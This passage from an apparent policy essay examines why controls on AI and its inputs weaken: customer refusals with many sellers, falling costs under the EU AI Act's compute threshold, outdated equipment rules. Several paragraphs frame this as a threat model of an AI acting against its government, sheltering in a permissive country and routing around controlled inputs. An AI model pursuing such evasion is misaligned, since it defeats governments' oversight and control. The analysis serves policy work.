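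Refusing dangerous customers works best when there are few sellers. If ten cloud companies each had a 95% chance of turning away a dangerous customer, and their mistakes were unrelated, the customer would have a 40% chance of finding one that accepted. With a single seller, the chance would be 5%. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, which is why governments could keep them out of China. In markets with many sellers, sharing information about refused customers would have a similar effect.

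Governments could also refuse to allow automated factories. Binder doubts that this would last, because a country that allowed them would soon be much richer, and any agreement to ban them would have to stop every other country from importing robots and AI systems. This is a good reason to expect some country to build them, but a weaker reason to expect that an AI acting against its own government could, since the AI would need a country willing to protect it.

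### Why thresholds lose force

Laws often apply only above a certain size. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a *systemic risk* if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly twice that much computing. That training run cost about $40 million, so a run at the threshold would have cost around $20 million in early 2023. If the computing power a dollar buys has since grown 49% a year, the same run would cost about $5 million in late 2026.

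Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If they cut the amount needed threefold a year, a model as capable as one that took 10^25 calculations to train in early 2023 would need about 2 × 10^23 three and a half years later, far below the threshold, and would cost roughly $100,000. If the total cost fell only 2.5-fold a year, as it did for copies of GPT-2, the model would cost about $800,000. In either case, a small company could train a model as capable as those the law originally covered without triggering it.

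Legislators can keep such a threshold current in two ways, but not both at once. To cover only the largest developers, they have to raise it as training runs grow, by about fivefold a year at recent rates. To keep covering a particular dangerous ability, they have to cut it to a third of its level each year. After three years, the first threshold would be 125 times the original and the second 1/27 of it. The second would also apply to many more developers each year, most of them harmless. *Explosive growth from AI automation* makes the related point that the falling cost of training may make lasting regulation infeasible, because governments would have to control many scattered developers.

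Regular revision helps, and some laws provide for it. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware, and a 2025 California law requires officials to review its definitions every year. Testing what a model can do would avoid guessing from its size, but testers must first know that the model exists.

Equipment rules go out of date for similar reasons. SMIC made 7 nm chips with machines that regulators had considered mainly tools for older processes, so a limit based on what a machine was designed to print would not have accounted for what skilled engineers could do with it. The planned American DNA framework was due to extend screening to much shorter orders in October 2026, but the presidential order then put the whole framework under revision.

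Controls last longest on inputs that stay expensive to reproduce. Nuclear material is still hard to make eighty years after the first bomb, and other companies still can't match ASML's EUV machines. An AI using established capacity would try to avoid those inputs, so controls on them would mainly limit an AI that needed frontier equipment. To restrain an AI that didn't need it, governments would have to watch large purchases of ordinary things, such as electricity, machine tools and memory chips, which most buyers want for legitimate reasons.
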